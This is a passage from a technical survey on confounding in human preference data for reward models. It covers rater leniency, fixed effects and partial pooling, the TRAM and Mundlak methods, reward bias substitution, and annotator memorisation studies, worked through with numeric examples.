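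A language model's labelling errors can also be related to the outcome. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) estimated the pay gap between remote and on-site jobs from 35,618 LinkedIn postings that a language model had labelled. The model rarely labelled an on-site job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs it caught. The estimated gap was 0.086 on the log scale before correction with a hand-checked sample and 0.14 after.

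More postings would not have helped. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, and the uncorrected 95% interval missed the true coefficient in every one. Someone who checked only the flagged postings would have thought the labels were excellent. A developer who uses a language model to flag flattering answers should therefore also read a sample of the answers it didn't flag, without seeing how raters scored them.

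A reward model takes the text itself as input, so these errors mostly affect analyses of what raters favour or reward models score highly. They can still mislead a developer who uses such an analysis to decide which biases to correct.

### Confounders inside a stratum

Even when one rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the answers may come from different models, and a stronger model may also write longer answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports votes on ten models that AI agents had trained. The models' median answer length correlated with their human ratings at 0.78, and the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. But progress on benchmarks also correlated with the ratings, at 0.73, so people may have been choosing better answers that happened to be longer.

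Votes from Compar:IA, a French government site for comparing chatbots, allow a partial test. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 127,092 votes on answers from 116 models. When they controlled for length, other formatting and language, a one standard deviation increase in the difference in bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning. When they also added a constant for each model, the figure fell to 11.0%. Users compared answers to their own prompts in both analyses, so holding the rater and the prompt fixed had not removed much of the association between bold text and model identity.

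The remaining 11.0% may also be too high, because a model might use more bold text in its better answers, and a constant for each model wouldn't correct for that. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating presentation from quality requires an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

Such an experiment is hard to do with length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare outputs that its designers generated at different levels of quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and people preferred it 66.9% of the time. In a follow-up, the same annotators judged pairs again after the designers reversed which output was longer. This comparison was matched on both the annotator and the original pair, but it still could not isolate the effect of length. Extra words may contain useful analysis, and generating a new output to a target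 length can change its quality in other ways.

Comparing only within groups can also make such confounding worse. *Sibling comparison designs* proves that estimates from within sibling pairs are more biased than ordinary ones whenever siblings are less alike in the confounder than in the feature under study.

For example, suppose that answer length has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from the prompt and 0.2 from the strength of the model. Neither length nor the prompt affects scores. But a stronger model writes better answers, and its score rises by 1 point for each unit of length that its strength adds. A pooled regression estimates the effect of length as 0.2/1 = 0.2 points per unit. Comparing answers within each prompt removes the variation in length that comes from the prompt and leaves only the variation that comes from model strength, so the estimate rises to 0.2/0.2 = 1. Pearl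 describes this amplification of bias when adjusting for an instrument. If the prompts also affected scores, comparing within them would remove the bias from prompts but enlarge the bias from model strength.

### Real quality between strata

Differences between groups sometimes reflect real differences in quality, and a fixed effect discards them. Suppose 5% of answers in an early batch and 95% in a later one cite their sources, and raters apply the same standards to both. With a constant for each batch, the analyst can use only the variance within batches, which is 0.0475 per answer, compared with 0.25 in the pooled data. That is 19% of the total, so the standard error becomes √(0.25/0.0475) = 2.3 times as large.

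If no early answer cited its sources and every later one did, no comparison within a group would include one answer with citations and one without, so the developer would have to ask raters to make that comparison.

Comparing only within groups can lead to worse decisions as well as lower precision. Subtracting each prompt's average made Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's six reward models worse at selecting answers from a large pool, because some prompts really had better answers than others.

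Adjusting for style carries a similar risk when better models also present their answers more clearly. In the Compar:IA data, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues checked the rankings against seven benchmarks of ability. Adjusting for formatting alone lowered the correlation with all seven, although the uncertainty interval for every change included zero. These results don't show whether the adjustment removed bias or real quality, and they don't justify assuming that an adjusted ranking measures ability better.

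### When a biased estimate is closer to the truth

A within-stratum estimate may have less bias than a pooled one and more random error. The root-mean-square error combines the two:

root-mean-square error = √(bias² + standard error²).

A pooled estimate with a bias of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.05 has a root-mean-square error of √(0.09 + 0.0025) = 0.304. An unbiased within-stratum estimate has a lower root-mean-square error only if its standard error is below 0.304.

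If only 4% of a feature's variation lies within strata, the within-stratum standard error is five times the pooled one. Which estimate is better then depends on the amount of data.

| Judgements | Pooled standard error | Pooled root-mean-square error | Within-stratum root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.304 | 0.250 |
| 40,000 | 0.025 | 0.301 | 0.125 |

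Most of the pooled estimate's error is bias, so more data barely improves it. With 2,500 judgements, though, it is still more accurate than the within-group estimate.

The figures in the last column hold only if the within-stratum estimate is unbiased. If measurement error halved a true effect of 0.5, the bias would be −0.25, and with 10,000 judgements the root-mean-square error would rise to √(0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.354. The pooled estimate would then be more accurate, despite its confounding.

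Analysts rarely know the bias, so they usually test whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, which economists call a Hausman test. With 10,000 judgements and an unbiased within-stratum estimate, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about √(0.0625 − 0.0025) = 0.245. At the 5% significance level, the test would detect a bias of 0.3 only about 23% of the time, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the pooled estimate is safe.

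The Incidental Economist's *Fixed vs. random effects. (Or, how to have fun at a party.)* summarises two simulation studies that found the test often unhelpful for choosing between fixed effects and random effects. Random effects are a form of partial pooling that can reduce random error while adding a little bias. One of the studies, by Clark and Linzer, gives a rule of thumb that the choice matters little when the feature varies mainly within strata, unless the feature and the stratum effects are extremely highly correlated.

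### Choosing the stratum

Smaller strata hold more influences constant but leave less to compare. Suppose 40 raters each score 600 answers, two for each of 300 prompts, spread evenly over ten batches. For half the prompts, the second answer comes from a newer model and arrives in a later batch. Each answer independently has a 20% chance of containing a table.

| One constant for each | Answers per stratum | Strata with and without tables | Variation in tables that remains |
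|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 600 | Nearly all | 99.8% |
| Rater and batch | 60 | Nearly all | 98% |
| Rater and prompt | 2 | 32% | 50% |
| Rater, prompt and batch | 1 or 2 | 11% | 25% |

Estimating a stratum's average uses up one answer's worth of variation, so a stratum of n answers keeps, on average, (n − 1)/n of its variation. The loss is negligible for a rater with 600 answers, but a stratum with only one answer keeps no variation at all.

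Real data would often lose more variation, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If the presence of a table had a correlation of 0.8 between the two answers to a prompt, only 10% of the variation would remain within strata defined by rater and prompt, and the standard error would be more than three times that of a pooled estimate.

The analyst can fit separate constants for raters and prompts instead of one for every combination of rater and prompt. If all 40 raters scored answers to the same 300 prompts, this would take 339 constants instead of 12,000. It assumes that a lenient rater is equally lenient on every prompt. Fitting a constant for each combination avoids that assumption but uses up half of the 24,000 scores.

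The best guide to which constants are necessary is how answers were matched with raters. If a company assigns answers to raters at random within each batch, rater leniency can't confound comparisons within a batch, although rater constants may still reduce random error. If raters choose their own tasks, the analyst needs a constant for each rater. If raters' standards also change from batch to batch, the analyst needs a constant for each combination of rater and batch.

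A level of grouping is unsuitable if it removes the effect the analysis is meant to measure. The gap in severity between the two reviewers of micro1's interview agent varied from batch to batch. Fitting a separate constant for each reviewer in each batch would have captured this variation exactly, but it would also have absorbed the improvement over time that the company wanted to measure.

Other choices depend on what the dataset contains. The Compar:IA release has no user identifiers, so nobody can stratify it by rater. In PRISM, each participant wrote their own prompts, so a constant for each prompt already includes the participant's leniency. Arena has one vote per prompt, so Fradkin and colleagues could not estimate how readily users would reject both answers to each prompt. Instead, they let this tendency vary with three numerical scores that summarise the prompt's text. Grouping similar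 prompts this way keeps more data, but differences between prompts with the same scores can still confound the result.

An analyst can fit the model at several levels and see whether the estimate changes. If the estimate is 0.40 with rater strata and 0.15 with rater-and-prompt strata, the difference could come from confounding by prompt, or from the second estimate using only the 32% of strata that contain both kinds of answer. Refitting the rater model on just the answers in those strata helps to show which. If it also gives about 0.15, the change probably comes from which prompts remain. If it still gives 0.40, confounding by prompt is more likely, but the analyst should also check how accurately the feature was measured. With accept-or-reject labels, the finer model should use the conditional method, because estimating a constant for every two-answer stratum would exaggerate the effect.

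## Partial pooling and training with rater identity as an input

A fixed effect relies entirely on a rater's own scores, so a few random errors can make an ordinary rater look lenient. Partial pooling moves each rater's estimate towards the average over all raters, and moves it furthest for raters with little data:

estimate = ω × (estimate from the rater's own data) + (1 − ω) × (average over all raters), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

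Here τ² is the variance of the true effects across raters, and V is the variance of the random error in this rater's own estimate. If that estimate is an average of n scores, V is the error variance of a single score divided by n.

*PEBS* estimates that offsets among PRISM participants have a standard deviation of 10.8 points on the 100-point scale (a variance of 115.7), and that the error in a single score has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. The participants it analysed gave between 6 and 144 ratings each. The table applies these figures to a rater whose own scores suggest they are 20 points more lenient than average.

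| | 6 ratings | 144 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| V | 92.0 | 3.8 |
| Weight on the rater's own data | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Partially pooled estimate of leniency | 11.1 | 19.4 |
| Typical error, rater's own data only | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| Typical error, average over all raters only | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Typical error, partial pooling | 7.2 | 1.9 |

This weight minimises the expected squared error, ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ². The first term comes from random error in the rater's own data, and the second from pulling the rater's estimate toward the average. To estimate τ², an analyst subtracts the average V from the variance of the raters' separate estimates, because random error makes raters look more different than they are. If the result is negative, the analyst sets τ² to zero and uses the average as every rater's estimate.

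Partial pooling is least accurate for unusual raters. If a rater is truly 30 points more lenient than average and gave six ratings, the estimate of their leniency would be about 17 points on average. The typical error would be 14.3 points, compared with 9.6 without pooling. *Fixed or Random Effects* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulations and notes that it matters most when the purpose is to identify extreme cases, such as unusually bad hospitals.

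### When leniency is related to the work

Standard partial pooling assumes, as fixed effects do not, that rater effects are unrelated to the responses each rater receives. Confounding by rater violates this assumption. The partially pooled estimate of a feature's effect is a weighted average of a comparison within raters and a comparison between raters' averages. If lenient raters receive longer answers, the comparison between raters reintroduces some of the confounding.

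He and colleagues derive the size of the bias for a large number of raters who each give n scores:

bias = (ρ τ m / w²) / (1 + m²/w² + (n − 1) τ²/σ²).

Here m is the standard deviation of raters' average answer length, w is the standard deviation of answer length within a rater's work, σ is the standard deviation of the error in a score, and ρ is the correlation between a rater's leniency and average answer length. The table uses the PRISM values for τ and σ, with ρ = 0.5 and m = w. The bias is in points per standard deviation of length.

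| Ratings per rater | No adjustment for raters | Partial pooling | Fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 144 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Collecting more ratings from each rater would reduce this bias, but recruiting more raters would not. The formula also explains why random effects looked safe in Clark and Linzer's simulations, which gave the group effects as much variance as the random error. With equal variances, the bias shrinks quickly as n grows. In PRISM, the group variance is only about 0.2 times the error variance. In simulations with 40 groups of 50, He and colleagues found that random effects had the larger root-mean-square error whenever ρ was above 0.3 or below −0.3, and the smaller one when ρ was near zero.

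The economist Yair Mundlak published a repair in 1978. The analyst adds each rater's average of the feature, x̄_j, as another variable:

score = β_0 + β x_ij + γ x̄_j + u_j + error,

where u_j is the partially pooled rater effect. Bell, Jones and Fairbrother (2017), in *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering*, explain that a standard random-effects model forces the comparisons within and between groups to share one coefficient. Adding the average lets them differ, so β becomes the within-rater estimate. In the example of the lenient and the harsh rater, β is −0.5, the true effect of length, and γ is 3.33. The lenient rater's share of long answers was 0.6 higher, and 0.6 × 3.33 = 2.0, the difference in leniency.

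He and his colleagues applied the repair to the maths scores of 5,130 American pupils in 370 schools. The estimated effect of a family's socioeconomic status was 0.183 with random effects and 0.157 with fixed effects. Adding the schools' averages to the random-effects model also gave 0.157.

For data grouped by both rater and batch, Baltagi (2023), in *The two-way Mundlak estimator*, proves that adding both rater and batch averages gives the same estimate as using rater and batch fixed effects. *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2023) notes that in linear models the estimate of β stays consistent even if the model wrongly assumes a straight-line relationship between leniency and the averages. But Baltagi and Liu (2026), in *Time Invariant Variables in the Mundlak and Hausman-Taylor Panel Data Models*, show that the coefficients on characteristics that never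 vary within a rater, such as native language, still come from comparing groups and so can remain confounded.

The analyst also has to choose which averages to add. In a second application, to kidney transplants, He and colleagues had 68 patient characteristics and 179 hospitals. They warn that too few averages can leave bias and too many can make the estimates unstable. This choice would be harder for the developer of a reward model, because the model takes whole texts as input.

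### Calibrating each rater in PRISM

PEBS applies partial pooling after a reward model has finished training. The study trained a model built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on preference pairs pooled across PRISM participants. It then fitted a line for each of 1,394 raters,

predicted score = α_j × reward + β_j,

and moved each slope α_j and offset β_j towards the average by the formula above. The table shows how well each version predicted ratings that the fit had not used.

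| Calibration | Root-mean-square error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | baseline |
| Separate slope and offset for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| Partially pooled slope and offset | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Most of the improvement came from calibrating raters individually, with or without pooling. The typical error was still 23 points on a 100-point scale. Partial pooling helped more when ratings were scarce. It beat the common calibration once a rater had five ratings, while separate fits needed about 20. But with about three ratings it did worse than the common calibration, which would not happen on average if the variances used in the weight were correct. Predictions also became less accurate for 28.1% of raters.

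The test held out ratings at random, so some held-out ratings came from the same conversations as the ratings used in the fit. Holding out whole conversations reduced the improvement to 5.88%. Holding out each rater's latest ratings reduced it only to 7.55%, so the calibrations were fairly stable over the study. A fixed slope and offset would still miss changes in a rater's judgement during the work, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers. Demographic information could not replace individual calibration. Of six characteristics, only gender had a statistically significant association with the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

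#### Why pair accuracy did not change

The model picked the response that the rater preferred in 68.34% of pairs, both with the common calibration and with partial pooling. For two responses with rewards r_1 and r_2, the difference between a rater's predicted scores is

(α_j r_1 + β_j) − (α_j r_2 + β_j) = α_j (r_1 − r_2).

If the slope is positive, the same response wins before and after calibration. One of the 1,394 slopes was slightly negative, but this did not affect the measured accuracy.

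The Bradley–Terry loss, which depends on the size of the gap as well as its sign, improved by 5.7%. *PEBS* attributes this to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but unusual slopes are a more likely explanation because the offsets cancel.

#### How much came from offsets

Partially pooled offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and slopes alone by 0.74%. The improvement from offsets remained when the rewards were permuted so that they no longer contained information about the responses, but the improvement from slopes required the real rewards. Most of the 8.58% therefore comes from knowing how generously a person usually scores, which requires no judgement about any response.

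This division may not hold on other datasets. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the full method reduced the error by 9.66%, but offsets alone and slopes alone each increased it. The method also assumes roughly normal variation between raters. On MultiPref, where annotators choose among five levels of preference, a formula based on that assumption predicted a 17.96% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.47%.

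#### Errors in the underlying reward model

Calibration can put different people's ratings on a common scale, but the reward model being calibrated is still trained on pooled data. Suppose confounding makes the model add 0.7 to the score of every long answer. A long answer that should score 3.0 then gets 3.7, which is higher than the score of a short answer that correctly gets 3.5. For a rater with a slope of 20 and an offset of 10, the predicted scores are 84 for the long answer and 80 for the short one. For a rater with a slope of 8 and an offset of 50, they are 79.6 and 78. The long answer scores higher for both raters because the slope and offset apply to the total score and cannot reduce the weight of length alone.

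A further experiment used the calibrated rewards to relabel the preference pairs, then trained new chatbots on those labels. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.81 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.90 for a Mistral model. These gains are weak evidence for the calibration itself because, with a positive slope, the calibrated and original rewards rank any two of a rater's responses identically. Relabelling with the original rewards would therefore have produced the same labels.

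### Training with the rater's identity

To change what the reward model learns, a developer can supply the rater's identity during training and score new responses without it. Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer and Marginalize*, developed such a method, TRAM, for data with unreliable labels. It works as follows:

1. A shared part of the network turns each input into an internal representation.
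2. One output layer receives the representation and the annotator's identity, and predicts the label. Its errors update the shared part.
3. A second output layer receives only the representation. It learns to predict the same labels, but its errors don't update the shared part.
4. After training, the developer uses only the second output layer.

If one annotator labels at random, the first output layer can learn to ignore the input whenever that annotator's identity appears, so the shared part is less likely to fit the random labels. The adversarial reward model of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead removes information about the rater's objective from the shared representation.

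Collier and colleagues tested TRAM on 10,000 photographs labeled by online workers. Accuracy on other photographs rose from 67.0% to 70.1%. The extra inputs included each worker's reaction time and experience, so worker identity alone may not account for the gain.

#### What averaging over raters removes

*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (2024) repeated a simulation by Collier and colleagues in which 30% of the labels were random, and found that TRAM and an ordinary network performed equally well after enough training. Both learned the average of all the labels for each input, including the random ones, so neither recovered the signal free of the random labels' influence.

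That average depends on who labelled which inputs, so TRAM's second output layer can remain confounded. Even if the first output layer has learned exactly how the lenient and the harsh rater each score long and short answers, the result still depends on how the developer averages over the two raters.

| Weight given to each rater | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Their share of the scores for that kind of answer | 0.8 × 5.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 4.6 | 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.9 |
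| One half | 0.5 × 5.0 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 4.0 | 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 4.5 |

TRAM's second output layer learns the first row because it fits the labels as they occur in the data. To get the second row, the developer would keep the first output layer, run it once with each rater's identity, and average the results with the same weights for every response. This estimates the average score each response would have received if both raters had judged every response.

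Collier and colleagues also tested an average of this kind, treating it as an approximation that requires annotators to be unrelated to inputs. They warn that real data often violate this requirement. A relationship between annotators and inputs makes the average worse at predicting the labels in the dataset, but it is also the reason a developer who wants to remove confounding should use fixed weights. The method still needs raters to overlap in the kinds of answers they score. If the harsh rater had never scored a long answer, the network's prediction for that combination would be a guess.

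#### When the identity input absorbs real quality

In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) varied the extra input to find out when it helps. They used the same photographs but chose a wrong label wherever a worker had given one, so only 35.4% of the training labels were correct. The table shows percentage accuracy for TRAM and for averaging the first output layer over sampled annotator information.

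| Extra input during training | TRAM | Averaging at use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Annotator information | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Whether the label is wrong | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| The label itself | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| The label itself, but only if it is wrong | 67.8 | 74.4 |

In the last two rows, absorption was useful when the extra input revealed only the wrong labels, because the network could fit the errors without using the photograph and the shared part learned mainly from correct examples. It was harmful when the input revealed every label. The network could then fit them all almost without using the photograph, so the shared part learned little.

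A rater's identity could absorb real differences in quality in the same way. If one rater scores only a strong chatbot's answers and another scores only a weak one's, identity predicts most of the difference in scores, so training teaches the network little about what makes the strong chatbot's answers better. This risk is smaller with pairwise choices if the order of the responses is random, because identity alone then can't predict which response is better. The network has to combine identity with the text, as it would to learn a person's taste.

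Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the network has corrected for differences between raters. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a random identifier for each example to the annotator information, TRAM's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 66.8%. The identifier contained no information about the raters' habits, but it gave the network another way to memorise wrong labels. Enlarging the shared part made the network rely less on the extra input and use the photographs to fit more of the wrong labels. Reward models built on large language models could have the same problem, though these experiments did not test any.

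### Checking a correction

A developer might test a corrected reward model on the original preference data, checking that it no longer favours length and still predicts people's choices. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that such tests cannot establish success. They distinguish four main outcomes of training a chatbot with the corrected reward:

| | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
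|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution of one bias for another |

Their proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data. Any score computed on the test data is identical in all four, even one that uses the true quality of each response. The cases differ only in the chatbot before training, and each leads to a different outcome.

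A simplified version of their setting shows why. Suppose length and expressed confidence are normally distributed in the original chatbot's responses, each with a variance of 1. A correction lowers the reward by 0.2 per unit of length, and the penalty for departing from the original chatbot has a strength of 0.1. At the optimum, average length falls by 0.2 × 1 / 0.1 = 2 units. Average confidence doesn't change if it is unrelated to length in the original chatbot's responses. If the two have a covariance of −0.5, so that shorter responses tend to sound more confident, average confidence rises by 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1 unit. This calculation doesn't use the test data. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

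Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. At the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The drop in trivia accuracy may have come directly from shorter answers rather than from a shift towards confidence, but checking only length would not have revealed the drop in either case.

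A correction can also appear successful because the test pools different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough evidence to establish success. Twelve showed that the resulting chatbot had improved but did not report the effect on a stated set of other unwanted features.

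Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can distinguish the four outcomes by comparing responses optimised for the original reward with responses optimised for the corrected one, provided the developer measures true quality and every unwanted feature in both sets. In practice, they recommend briefly training a chatbot with each reward, or using each reward to choose the best of several responses. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two different starting chatbots. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user), but a bias that nobody measures could still grow.

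To test a correction for rater effects, a developer can measure quality with new human judgements if they randomly assign raters to the two sets of responses or have each rater compare one response from each set. Otherwise, the test could reproduce the confounding that the correction was supposed to remove.

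## Whether reward models learn who rated instead of what is good

A standard reward model is never given the rater's identity, but the prompt may reveal it, because raters who write their own prompts have favourite subjects and phrases. A model that learns to recognise these could predict the raters' choices without learning much about what makes an answer good. This worry combines three claims, each stronger than the one before.

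| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The text reveals who rated it | Train a model to identify the rater from the text alone |
| The reward model uses that information | Add the rater's identity as an input and check whether predictions improve |
| Using it worsens scores for new raters | Compare accuracy on raters left out of training with accuracy on a random split of equal size |

Suppose two raters each write half the prompts. One writes formally and chooses the longer answer 80% of the time, while the other writes casually and chooses it 30% of the time. One reward model always scores the longer answer higher. Another scores the longer answer higher after formal prompts and the shorter answer higher after casual ones. The table shows how often each model would predict the rater's choice, assuming both tastes are equally common among new raters.

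| | Same raters, new prompts | New raters, style unrelated to taste | New raters, same link between style and taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours length | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Goes by the prompt's style | 75% | 50% | 75% |

The model that relies on style would score 20 points higher in a test on the same raters. If the link between style and taste is a coincidence in these two people, that model is worse for everyone else. But if formal writers generally like long answers, it has learned a legitimate effect of context.

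Giving a model the rater's identity tests the middle claim only indirectly. If its predictions improve, identity helps to predict the labels, so training favors inferring it. But a model that had already inferred the rater perfectly from the text would not improve. A more direct test would be to rewrite prompts in another person's style without changing the request, and check whether the model's ranking changes.

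A random split used for comparison must be the same size as the held-out-rater split, because a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself, and it must keep related judgements together. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and nine responses make 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when the researchers shuffled these pairs together as if they were unrelated. If pairs from one ranking fall on both sides of a random split, they can inflate accuracy on that split and make held-out raters look harder to predict than they are.

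*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats leakage between examples as a separate problem from confounding. In its homepage data, balancing the topics removed a confounder, but information still leaked between examples from the same snapshot. The AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, was suspiciously high at 0.86, compared with 0.75 in an independent estimate without the confounding.

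### Annotators who write the questions

The three tests predate most work on reward models. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) applied them to OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MNLI, datasets for which crowdworkers wrote much of the text. The first two contain multiple-choice questions. For MNLI, each worker read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. Geva and her co-authors trained the language model BERT with and without the annotator's identifier.

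| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The improvement on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two were statistically significant.

BERT could also recognise some of the most productive annotators from the text alone. For the top five in CommonsenseQA, it achieved F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 means it found all of a person's examples and attributed no one else's to them. It scored 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but less than 0.5 for the top annotators in MNLI.

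To test on new annotators, the researchers held out either one of the five most productive annotators or a group of five who had each written little. They then compared accuracy with that on a random split of the same size.

| Dataset | Change with one productive annotator held out | Change with five minor annotators held out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5 to +8.2 points | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
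| CommonsenseQA | −3.8 to +7.7 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | −3.0 to +4.6 points | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Each range covers five splits. The drop of 23.3 points came from a test set of about 44 questions, so that figure is imprecise. But accuracy fell by more than 12 points for all five groups in OpenBookQA, which is hard to attribute to chance. The other two datasets show no consistent drop.

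A model may be less accurate on a new annotator's examples because that person writes harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out annotator's examples into the training set, and removed other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were just hard, training on a few more of them should make little difference. For the top five annotators in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points relative to the random split. In MNLI it hardly changed, so difficulty probably explains most of the variation there.

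This check is better at ruling out difficulty as an explanation than at identifying what the model learned. One person's questions may share subjects as well as habits of phrasing, and the added examples would have exposed the model to both.

A later study suggests that models don't always score lower on questions from new annotators. For *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) collected 1,225 reading-comprehension questions from 73 people. Models trained on questions from randomly chosen annotators scored between 86.6% and 88.6% on the other annotators' questions. Models trained on the same number of questions drawn from everyone scored between 86.3% and 88.4%. The researchers describe their work as replicating the earlier result, but these averages show no drop in scores on new annotators' questions.

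They did find that training on particular annotators could hurt performance. They looked for signs of mental shortcuts, such as finishing quickly or copying phrases from the passage, and trained models on the third of annotators who showed each sign most strongly. On six of seven measures, these models did worse than models trained on random annotators, by up to 3.5 points. Performance depended more on which annotators supplied the training data than on whether the test annotators were new.

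### From question writers to raters

In these datasets, the same person wrote the text and determined the correct answer, so if an annotator always makes the right option the longest, a model can predict the label from length. In preference data, language models write the responses, so a rater's style appears only in the prompt, which is the same for both responses. That style can help predict the choice only if it reveals which features of a response the rater likes. Knowing how lenient the rater is doesn't help, because leniency affects both responses equally.

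The results on question writers therefore apply most directly to datasets whose raters write the prompts, such as PRISM and Community Alignment, and to logs of ordinary chatbot use. If a company instead assigns other people's prompts to raters at random, the text contains no information about who will judge it, so a reward model can learn the rater pool's average taste but cannot recognise individual raters. If the assignment changes from batch to batch, the text could still be linked to the pool.

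### Counterfactual memorisation in PRISM and Community Alignment

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for such effects in reward models by measuring memorisation. They asked how much better a model predicts a choice if that choice was in its training data:

memorisation = TM − TG.

TM (training memorisation) is the average probability that models trained on a pair give to the response the rater chose. TG (testing generalisation) is the same average for models not trained on that pair. Memorisation is TM minus TG, so if the averages are 0.9 and 0.6, it is 0.3. The measure is called counterfactual because it compares what a model learned with what it would have learned without the pair.

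The study used 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English-language part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets, with every pair included in 20 subsets and held out of five. They assigned people rather than pairs to the subsets, which kept each person's judgements together. To avoid confusing one person's effect with another's, they also searched for an assignment in which no two people were held out together in more than three of their five runs.

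All the models started from a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama. Accuracy was highest after one pass through the training data, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment. The researchers deliberately continued to three passes to study memorisation, and accuracy fell to 63% and 69%. A developer who stopped when accuracy peaked would probably see less memorisation.

They then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation from features of the responses and from the datasets' records. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to calculate the average contribution of each group of features.

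| Group of features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the responses | 0.45 | not applicable |
| How strongly people preferred the chosen response | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Rater's background | 0.06 | 0.19 |

#### Response models in PRISM

In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which models wrote the responses, rather than who rated them. The 21 models in the dataset have recognisable styles, and the reward models favoured some of them. When a less favoured model's response won, the reward models often predicted the choice badly unless they had trained on it.

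The reward models ranked the 21 models in much the same order as people did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. A model's style may therefore be a rough guide to quality that raters really saw, so relying on it is not clearly a mistake, even if it fails when a usually weak model gives a good answer. Model identity by itself explained only 2% of the variation in memorisation and depended on the other features for its predictive power.

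The raters' backgrounds contributed little in PRISM, ranking seventh of twelve groups of features. The dataset records age, education, religion and much else about each rater, so if reward models were mainly learning what kind of person was rating, that should be easiest to detect there.

#### A recruitment wave in Community Alignment

Background mattered more in Community Alignment, mostly because of people with no education beyond secondary school, who supplied about 22% of the pairs. The reward models predicted this group's choices less well than other people's even after training on them, and the gap was larger without that training, so memorisation was high for this group.

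No reward model received anyone's education as an input. Verhoeven and his co-authors found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or the topics they discussed. The clearest difference was that almost all of the group had been recruited in a second wave that targeted less educated people.

| Share of users | At most secondary education | More education |
|---|---|---|
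| First wave | 2% | 85% |
| Second wave | 13% | 1% |

Education and recruitment wave coincide so closely that the study can't show which one matters. The 2% of first-wave users who had little education could help separate the two. If the models predicted these users' choices as well as those of other first-wave users, something about the second wave would be a more likely cause than education.

Verhoeven and his co-authors conclude that the reward models memorise this trait through the users' prompts and preferences. But memorisation can be high even if a model doesn't identify any users. Suppose the second wave had clicked at random. A model trained without their data would predict their choices no better than chance, while a model trained on those choices could memorise some of them, so memorisation would be high. Random clicking would also explain why these choices were harder to fit during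 training. Unusual but sincere tastes could produce the same pattern.

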